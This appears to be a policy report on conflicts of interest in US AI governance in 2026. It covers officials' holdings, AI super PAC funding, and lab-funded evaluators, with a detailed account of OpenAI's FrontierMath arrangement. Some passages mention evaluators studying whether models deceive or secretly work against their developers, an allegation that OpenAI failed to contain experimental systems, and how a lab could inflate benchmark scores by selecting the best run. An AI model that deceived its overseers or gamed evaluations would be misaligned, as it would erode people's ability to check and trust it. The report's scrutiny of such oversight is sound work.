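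The Senate confirmed Clayton by 51 votes to 47 on 28 July (Behrmann, 2026, *Ex-SEC Chief Jay Clayton Confirmed as Director of National Intelligence*). His agreement gave him 90 days to sell, and the deadline of 26 October fell about three weeks after Trump gave him the AI role. Until he sold each holding, he had to stay out of matters affecting it, and he may not buy any of them back without consulting ethics officials. Within the same 90 days, he also had to certify his compliance in a document that the ethics office posts online.

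An earlier case suggests that an official who misses such a deadline may not face a quick response. In July 2025, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2025) complained that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had not publicly certified the sales in his own agreement, which were also due within 90 days of his confirmation, and said he might not have made them. The group addressed its complaint to Jamieson Greer, who was both acting director of the ethics office and Trump's trade representative. Trump had dismissed the office's Senate-confirmed director that February.

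Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are now members of the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Section 208 does not apply to presidents or vice presidents, so Vance could lawfully take part in decisions that affected his own investments.

### Moving between labs and government

An official who owns no shares in AI companies may still hope to work for one she oversees. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested frontier models and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. She left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. There is no public evidence that she favoured Anthropic while in office, and her institute had no power to block a release. But her successors know that such jobs exist, and that a lab might not offer one to someone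 whose report had delayed its launch.

The prospect of a job at an AI lab may also encourage an official to evaluate models more rigorously, because a lab that wants to find its models' flaws has reason to hire someone who has found some. Whether this outweighs the incentive to be lenient probably depends on whether she expects to be hired for her technical skill or her government contacts.

US law has separate rules for people entering and leaving government. For a year, an official arriving from a private organisation generally has to stay out of specific matters in which that organisation is a party. Clayton's agreement applies this rule to Pine Valley Golf Club, where he was a trustee. A lab employee who joined the government therefore could not help award her old lab a contract during that year, but she could help write rules for all labs if she no longer had a financial interest in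 hers.

Once an official starts negotiating for a job, section 208 treats the prospective employer's financial interests as her own, and she has to withdraw from matters that affect them. The rule doesn't cover a job she hopes for but hasn't discussed with anyone. After she leaves, section 207 permanently bars her from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter she worked on, such as a particular contract. Senior officials also may not lobby their former agency for one year. These rules still allow her to start the new job the day after she leaves and to advise her new colleagues on how to deal with her former ones.

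Clayton himself left the SEC in December 2020, and by March 2021 he was already chairman of Apollo and back at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which paid him $3.6 million, according to his 2026 report. A longer cooling-off period would make such jobs less tempting, but it would also deter people from joining the government, especially technical staff whose careers would suffer from a year or two away from their field.

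### Whether barring investors would bar expertise

Defenders of people like Sacks argue that those who understand AI best have usually invested in it, so a strict rule would leave policy to people who don't understand the technology. The makeup of the science council that Sacks co-chairs reflects this view. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) found that all of the council's first 13 members stood to gain from AI. They include Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia gets nearly 90 per cent of its revenue from data centres and AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The only academic, the physicist John Martinis, also co-founded a quantum computing company.

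US law (section 208(b)(3)) already lets the government waive the ban for a special government employee on a formal advisory committee if its need for that person outweighs the conflict. The waivers for Sacks used a different test, which depends only on whether an interest is small enough to ignore. The government would have been more candid if it had admitted that his interests were large and explained why it needed him anyway. Other people could then have disputed the explanation, for example by naming someone equally qualified with fewer investments.

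Article 68 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires experts on the scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office to be independent of any AI provider. The office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the panel can warn it that a model poses a serious risk. Each expert must write a declaration of interests for publication, and the office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. The public can therefore compare an expert's advice with the expert's interests, which it could not do when Sacks received his first waiver.

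Requiring advisers to be independent excludes the lab employees who know unreleased models best. Independence is also hard to define. Academic machine learning researchers often have ties to companies, so the AI Office may have to decide whether a professor with a research grant from Google is independent of Google. A declaration would at least let others see the grant and argue about it. An adviser with an undeclared grant would not necessarily face a criminal charge, unlike an official who breaks section 208.

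The choice of Clayton weakens the argument from expertise, since the administration gave its main AI post to someone with no background in the technology industry. His knowledge of securities law and intelligence may be useful, but he will depend on others to tell him what AI models can do. If he relies mostly on Sacks, Huang and the labs, their conflicts of interest will influence him even if he has sold every share on his list.

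Investors' expertise is also a better reason to consult them than to let them decide. Huang can tell the government how soon a foreign company could copy one of Nvidia's chips, and an official with no stake in Nvidia can decide whether to allow the chip's export. This works only if the official can tell when the advice is self-serving, so she needs her own engineers or advisers with opposing interests. If everyone on a council profits from AI, the members may correct each other about chips, but they have little reason to disagree about whether AI should grow more slowly.

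Selling investments often costs officials less than it might seem. An official who bought Nvidia shares for $100,000 and sells them for $400,000 would owe $60,000 on the gain at a 20 per cent tax rate. If she first gets a certificate of divestiture from the ethics office, she can postpone the tax by putting the proceeds into a diversified fund or government bonds. Special government employees are not eligible, so Sacks could not have used one, and stakes in a venture fund are much harder to sell than Nvidia shares. Congress could extend the certificates to temporary advisers, which would remove one good excuse for keeping the shares but give some very rich people a tax break.

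## AI companies' political spending and dependence on government

David Sacks influenced AI policy from inside the government, but investors and executives can also influence it from outside by paying for election advertising. In the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and their leaders gave tens of millions of dollars to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Officials also have power over AI companies because they can grant or withhold contracts and favourable rules. A lab that supports or opposes a law may therefore be acting out of conviction, self-interest or fear of reprisal.

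### What the filings show

Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025. The table shows the donations listed in its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers the rest of that year.

| Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | $25 million, half attributed to each founder | 22 August |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | $12.5 million | 12 September |
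| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million | 12 September |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | 22 August |

The committee filed this report with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on 30 January 2026, more than five months after the first gifts. A search of it for donors employed by OpenAI would find only half of the Brockmans' $25 million, because Anna Brockman's employer field contains only a note that the committee had asked for the information. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* points out that Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, which the report also doesn't mention. An incentive map would have to add both Anna Brockman's connection to OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's investment in it.

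FEC forms don't record which laws a donor wants, and lobbying reports fill only part of this gap. A company that employs lobbyists must report each quarter roughly how much it spent on lobbying and which bills its lobbyists worked on, but not which side it took or which members of Congress they met. If a lab reports spending $900,000 on lobbying about four bills, including one on AI audits, a reader can't tell whether the lab supported the audits or how much of the money it spent on that bill.

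Campaign advertisements are even less useful for tracking these incentives. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one that praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" without mentioning AI directly. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyses more than 300 online video campaigns. The Leading the Future network supported both Gober and Ben McAdams of Utah, but one ad called Gober a "MAGA warrior" while another, from the network's Democratic arm, said McAdams had "fought back against MAGA".

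### What the filings miss

Some nonprofits can spend money on elections without naming their donors. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, such nonprofits and shell companies spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in the 2024 election cycle. The campaign finance tracker Citation Needed shows that both of the big AI political spending networks include such a nonprofit. Leading the Future has Build American AI, and its pro-regulation rival, Public First, has Public First Action. When Public First Action gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit as the donor, so the public can't see who funded the nonprofit.

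Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's share is publicly known because the company announced it. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on condition that none of it go towards influencing a candidate's election.

The condition may not have kept Anthropic's money from helping candidates indirectly. Suppose a nonprofit has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A lab then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can use the lab's money for education and spend all of the other $40 million on elections, which doubles its election budget. The public filings don't show whether Public First Action did anything like this.

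Information about donors can also arrive too late for voters. Building the Future, a super PAC linked to Leading the Future, supported the Republican Darline Graham in the last weeks of South Carolina's Senate race. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts its spending on her at $2.51 million. Voters could see how much the committee was spending on Graham but not who was funding it. On 1 December, four weeks after the vote, the tracker's latest figure for the committee's income was still the one from 30 September, which was zero.

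It can be just as hard to find out who received the money. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules.

Political groups can also announce far more money than they have reported. By April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its main committee had reported $50.3 million for 2025, and its next filing, Leading the Future (2026), added $25.2 million. The remaining amount, about $64 million, was probably a mixture of pledges and money held by affiliates. Donors can withdraw a pledge, as Brockman later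 did, but the announced total may still deter a legislator from sponsoring an AI bill.

### What each side wanted, and what it got

The networks disagreed most about whether Congress should pass a single set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Build American AI urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would do this, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Leading the Future (2025) called for a "consistent national regulatory framework". A good argument for one is that small companies may struggle to follow 50 different state laws, but weak national rules would remove the stricter protections that some states have passed.

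The figures for the two big networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and those for Meta from the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main known backers | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, its chief executive and staff | Meta |
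| Laws sought | Light federal rules that override state laws | Safety standards, transparency, whistleblower protection | Fewer state AI laws |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | $1.9 million by 22 June 2026 |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 | No overall count |

Meta had put $65 million into two other committees, one of them for California, but both were still inactive in June. The unspent money may still have had some effect, if state legislators were careful not to provoke Meta into spending it.

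Leading the Future's better record doesn't show that its money was more effective, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and were likely to win anyway. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Supporting a likely winner can still be useful to a donor who wants access to the new member of Congress, and a gift made for that purpose fits Thompson's account of institutional corruption.

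The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI regulation law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Other legislators may have learned from the race that sponsoring an AI law brings millions of dollars of attack advertising, though they could also have noticed that it can bring even more spending in support.

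Two other politicians who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, although committees in or close to Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on her, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). Voters' opinions of AI may have mattered more than either network's money. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

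Winning candidates also didn't always agree with their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. McAdams has called for federal guardrails. But the network doesn't need every candidate to agree with it, because stopping a law in Congress is much easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block stricter rules.

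### Gifts by the labs' leaders

The Brockmans also gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump. That made Greg Brockman its largest donor in the second half of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*. His largest earlier gift was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. He told WIRED, as quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, that he wanted to support politicians who backed AI despite its unpopularity, and that the mission was "bigger than companies". OpenAI called the gifts personal.

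Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* (Hindustan Times) reports that several Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in the same quarter. The tracker also lists gifts from Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, of $100,000 to each of the network's partisan arms.

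These gifts are small compared with the donors' shareholdings. If a law raised OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, Brockman would gain about $300 million, so a $25 million gift would pay for itself if it made that law 8.3 percentage points more likely. Amodei would gain about $200 million from a law that raised Anthropic's value by 1 per cent. His $1 million gift would pay for itself if it made that law half a percentage point more likely, or 2.5 points if he left out the gains on the 80 per cent of his equity that he has pledged to charity.

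It is more reasonable to expect half a point from one donor than eight, so by this measure self-interest explains Amodei's gift more easily than Brockman's. But the calculation assumes that each man's preferred law would raise his company's value, which is doubtful for Amodei. The audits he wants would cost Anthropic money and would help its share price only if they hurt its rivals more or made customers trust the whole industry.

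Brockman had promised Leading the Future another $25 million for 2026. OpenAI's employees objected strongly after the campaign against Bores, and by 1 October he had told them he had no plans to make the second gift. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) documents the dispute using internal Slack messages that Lovely obtained.

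The employees could act because Brockman's first gift was public. If he had given the money to Build American AI instead, they might never have heard about it. Some may have objected for financial reasons rather than on principle, since most of them probably own OpenAI shares and the gifts had also led to QuitGPT, an online campaign asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

### What Anthropic's refusal could cost

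Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a safety position can hurt a company commercially. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk because of the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon contract Anthropic signed in July 2025 was worth at most $200 million, a tiny fraction of the company's cash reserves.

The designation could cost Anthropic much more than the contract if it also scares off other customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, and about 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales through them. If their customers had cut their purchases of Claude by 5 per cent to avoid trouble with the government, Anthropic would have lost about 2.4 per cent of its revenue. A lab that depended more on government customers would find it harder to refuse.

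The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use a product within the law. It could have acted on that view by cancelling the contract and buying from another lab. The designation went further because it discourages others from dealing with Anthropic.

The Commerce Department's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 looks more like a response to a real security concern than punishment, since Baeza Garcia's article notes that the government lifted its controls after the company added safeguards. Anthropic had warned that highly capable models could threaten hospitals and power grids if malicious people gained access to them. Such warnings give officials grounds to restrict a lab's products, and executives at other companies may conclude that it is safer to say less.

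The rewards for supporting the government are less targeted than these penalties. Trump has tried to speed up permits for data centres and to challenge state AI laws, which helps Anthropic as well as the companies whose leaders gave him money. A donor might still hope for better access to officials, or for protection in a dispute. Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. came months before Anthropic's designation, so he can't have been reacting to it.

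Anthropic warns investors about political backlash in its prospectus. The warning is weak evidence of how much the company expects to lose, because investors can sue over omitted risks, so lawyers list many that never happen. It does confirm that Anthropic considered the risk worth disclosing. The directors may lawfully accept some of these losses, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI.

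### Telling the motives apart

Critics say Anthropic wants regulation to hold back its competitors, while Amodei says his concern is authentic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). The amounts Anthropic has spent can't reveal its motive, because a company might spend $40 million to prevent a disaster or to burden a rival. It is more useful to look for situations where the two motives would lead to different behaviour.

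| Situation | Conviction | Self-interest | Fear of reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule would cost the lab more than its rivals | Supports it anyway | Opposes it | Does what officials seem to want |
| The lab's market position changes | Keeps its view | Changes its view if the rule becomes more or less profitable | Keeps its view |
| Officials threaten the lab | Keeps its view | Compares the penalty with the gain | Changes its view or goes quiet |
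| Legislators invite amendments | Asks for changes that reduce the danger | Asks for changes that cut its costs or raise its rivals' | Avoids asking for anything controversial |

Companies have several motives at once, and people inside a lab may disagree. Their convictions can also change for good reasons, such as new research showing that a danger is smaller than it seemed.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is fairly good evidence that it did not choose its position on regulation out of fear. It made its second gift to Public First Action in July, after the Pentagon's designation and the suspension of its models. The Wall Street Journal reported that the gift could restart the company's feud with the White House. But we can't tell from this whether Anthropic acted from conviction or self-interest, since a company that expected to profit enough from stricter rules might also have taken the risk.

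When a lab says nothing about a policy, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is afraid or has no opinion. A company might support AI audits in private, for example, but stay out of the debate because it fears losing a contract. One sign of fear would be a lab that supported a type of rule but stopped mentioning it after officials punished a competitor for supporting it.

### California's SB 1047

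SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is a useful test because OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides on it. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. California's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

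Anthropic did not support the first version of California's SB 1047, and in July 2024 it asked legislators to narrow the state's powers to act before a model had caused any harm. After they amended the bill, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced it, arguing that the federal government should regulate these risks and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building large models, supported it. Newsom vetoed it that September.

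Compliance costs alone can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic split over the bill, because both were training models large enough for it to cover. The bill also doesn't fit the usual charge that big labs want regulation to keep out startups, since it would have exempted a startup that spent less than $100 million on training a model. Even if the bill had hurt some other large competitor, both labs would have benefited.

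This leaves two explanations for Anthropic's support: its leaders may have worried more about catastrophes than OpenAI's did, or the company may have expected to gain more from regulation because it sold itself as the safer lab. Its amendments fit either explanation, because they made the bill cheaper for Anthropic and addressed its stated worry that nobody yet knew which precautions would work.

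Amodei's later position doesn't settle the matter either. In June 2026 he proposed a power to block releases, which would mean acting before any harm occurred. AI models had become far more capable by then, which would give someone with sincere concerns good reason to ask for stricter rules. But Anthropic had also become rich enough to pay for almost any audit, so such rules would have cost it relatively less than before.

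OpenAI's stated objection is easier to test. If it opposed SB 1047 mainly because a state was making the rules, it should have supported a federal bill with similar audits and penalties. If it supported only a weaker federal bill that overrode state laws, it probably also objected to how strict the rules were. Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future would be poor evidence either way, because they were his own money and his employees publicly disagreed about them.

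Fear of reprisal probably mattered little in 2024, since neither lab had yet faced anything like the Pentagon's designation. To choose between the remaining explanations, an investigator would need internal records, such as the labs' estimates of what the bill would cost them and their competitors, or early drafts of their letters. Musk's lawsuit and the leaked Slack messages about Brockman's gifts show that labs keep candid records of such arguments, but lobbying law doesn't require labs to publish them.

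## Evaluators and auditors funded by the companies they judge

If Congress adopts the mandatory audits that Dario Amodei has asked for, the auditors may depend on the labs they audit. An outsider can't test an unreleased model unless the lab provides it, and many evaluators also need the lab's money. An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding can lose that access and funding, even if nobody at the lab asks for a milder report.

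Suppose a small testing firm, Northgate, has a $10 million-a-year contract with an AI lab. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10 to 30 per cent, so writing one would cost Northgate an average of $2 million of next year's revenue (0.2 × $10 million). Even if its staff own no shares in the lab, unlike many of the lab's own evaluators, they have a strong reason to be gentle. A charity that tested the same models for free would lose no fee, but it might lose access to the models.

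Labs do have reasons to want strict evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessments, and a serious flaw that a lab misses may hurt it later. The conflict of interest is worst when a finding would delay a launch or publicly embarrass the lab.

### The FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and said it had solved just over 25 per cent of them. Other leading models had managed less than 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch released a new version of the FrontierMath paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

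Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, owned them, and had access to the questions and nearly all the solutions. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and most believed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch had told them not to email the problems, to prevent leaks. Some knew that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, when a contractor described it in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

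Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in reply. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who was funding the work or that OpenAI could see much of the data. Epoch later said the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could disclose that much but not name the company, in which case Epoch was partly responsible for what the mathematicians didn't know. Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to go public before the November launch, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

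Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Readers urged him to get this in writing, though one contributor doubted that anybody could check whether OpenAI kept the agreement. That doubt was reasonable, since *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported.

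A lab can also benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it. Suppose it has 20 experimental versions of a model, each able to solve 20 per cent of such problems. On 300 problems, luck typically moves a score up or down by about 2.3 percentage points (the standard deviation, √(0.2 × 0.8 / 300)). If the lab tests all 20 versions and reports only the best score, that score will be about 24 per cent on average, even though the version that earned it is no better than the others.

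Epoch's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This can expose a large exaggeration but not a small one, because chance alone can shift a score on 50 problems by nearly 6 points. The set also wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its record 25 per cent on the supposedly independent benchmark, so nobody independent had checked the score. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said that Epoch was still developing it. He thought the score was legitimate but said that Epoch could not yet vouch for it.

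Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December, and OpenAI may have let its version use more computing power, so Epoch's result doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish both proactively. These changes address the secrecy but not Epoch's dependence on industry funding, and OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems. Epoch says it approached several other funders before turning to OpenAI. One reader estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that's roughly right, a single foundation could have removed the conflict by funding the benchmark itself, for less than it costs to employ a few senior engineers.

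### What evaluators disclose about money

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. This rule protects METR from the loss that worries Northgate, but METR still depends on the labs for access.

Other testers are funded differently, and a lab's list of them can obscure this. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that "independent third party labs such as METR, Apollo Research, and Pattern Labs" had worked with it to validate key risks. METR refuses money from labs, while Pattern Labs is a commercial security company that needs paying customers. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has explained in some detail what it may see and publish during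 its current work at OpenAI. To judge Apollo's independence, a reader would also need to know whether it is paid for this work, how much, and what share of its income comes from labs.

Conflicts can arise from jobs as well as fees. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers behind the Transparency Index, took a job in October 2025 at Google, which the index scores. The team disclosed this in a footnote on the first page, adding that it had finalised every score before he started, that he did no further work on the project, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

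This is a good example because readers learn about both the conflict and the team's response to it. It would be better if it also included when Klyman and Google began discussing the job, because people can favour a future employer before they start work. There is no sign of this in the scores, since Google's fell six points from the year before.

### Donors who own lab shares

METR's rule covers AI companies and their executives, but not a lab's ordinary employees or outside investors, who also give to charity. David Sacks and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The question is fair, though Sacks also has AI investments.

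Some of the largest donors to AI safety are also early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also took part. Anthropic's seven founders may add much more money. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes, which are worth about $20 billion each, for a total of roughly $112 billion. If 1 per cent of that went to groups that evaluate AI, those groups would receive about $1.1 billion.

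Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year and gets 40 per cent of it from people whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares. If its report cut the share price by 10 per cent and these donors gave 10 per cent less, the evaluator would lose $800,000. If the report offended them and they stopped giving, it would lose $8 million. The evaluator therefore has much more to lose from offending these donors than from lowering the share price.

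Donors can shape the field without threatening or suppressing anyone if they prefer to fund groups that help labs build AI more safely over groups that want labs to stop. After ten years, the first kind would have most of the staff and the second would look marginal. People always fund what they believe in, Anthropic's employees disagree with each other about plenty, and the donors may be right. But an evaluator should be able to survive publishing something its donors would hate, and it's hard to know whether it could until it tries.

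Donors could pay several years of grants in advance so that evaluators don't need to worry about next month's share price. Evaluators could limit the percentage of their income that comes from people with shares in any one lab. They could also publish that percentage, so outsiders could check Sacks's complaint without learning any donor's name.

### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models during training, talk to staff, and check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments.

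Anthropic pays for Accenture's work as an "embedded evaluator". *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic admitted, in the same announcement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive, and METR is discussing a role that it would fund itself.

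On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that labs should not own or govern an independent evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

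Accenture could afford to lose this contract more easily than a small firm could. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. The bigger worry is that Accenture also helps companies adopt AI, including Claude, so a report that frightened Claude's customers could hurt Accenture's own sales. If METR examined the same models without payment, readers could compare the two reports.

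OpenAI took longer and offered less. In September it published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the lab time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. California sued OpenAI the same day, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental AI systems, according to TheWrap. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

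The terms differ a good deal. These come from thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two sides have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment.
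- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. thezvi also writes that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence, but an evaluator that OpenAI might want to buy still has an unusual reason to please OpenAI.

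OpenAI's control over its employees' conversations with evaluators may matter more than any fee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no outside evaluator has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets serious. An engineer with a concern would know this, and that OpenAI had just dismissed Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for METR, partly over how he had communicated with METR.

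Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In both cases Apollo can tell readers how the omission limits its conclusions. This protects readers, who would at least know that something was missing, unlike the mathematicians who worked on FrontierMath.

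Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Korbak and the two researchers dismissed with him, who know the company from the inside, make a similar complaint. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

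To OpenAI's credit, it invited METR back in November, even though METR had helped to write an embarrassing report on the Hugging Face attack in August after only six days on site. Evaluators evidently don't always lose access when they report unwelcome findings. But the attack was already public, so excluding METR would have looked bad. OpenAI will face a harder test when an assessor finds something that nobody outside the company has heard of.

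### State laws and the White House accord

Labs could withdraw from all of these agreements or let them expire. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that from 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A compliance audit checks whether a lab followed the rules, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

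The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by those on it. It would apply to audits that another state law requires. SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk, doesn't require labs to hire an outside auditor, so the register would do little about frontier labs until another law required them to hire one.

In September, the heads of several labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. So a lab can choose its assessors, negotiate what they may see, and count the result towards its promise to the president.

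The table compares these arrangements with the audit of a listed company's accounts. Where a law or agreement does not settle a point, the table gives the likely answer.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Independence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | No settled standard |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no lab money; fees for the others are unclear | OpenAI can decline to extend the work | OpenAI's own protocols on conflicts and cooling-off periods |
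| Illinois SB 315 | The lab | The lab | Probably the lab | Auditor must be an independent third party |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | The company under audit | The company under audit | Probably the company | Public registration |
| White House accord | The lab | Probably the lab | Probably the lab | A promise of independence, without legal force |
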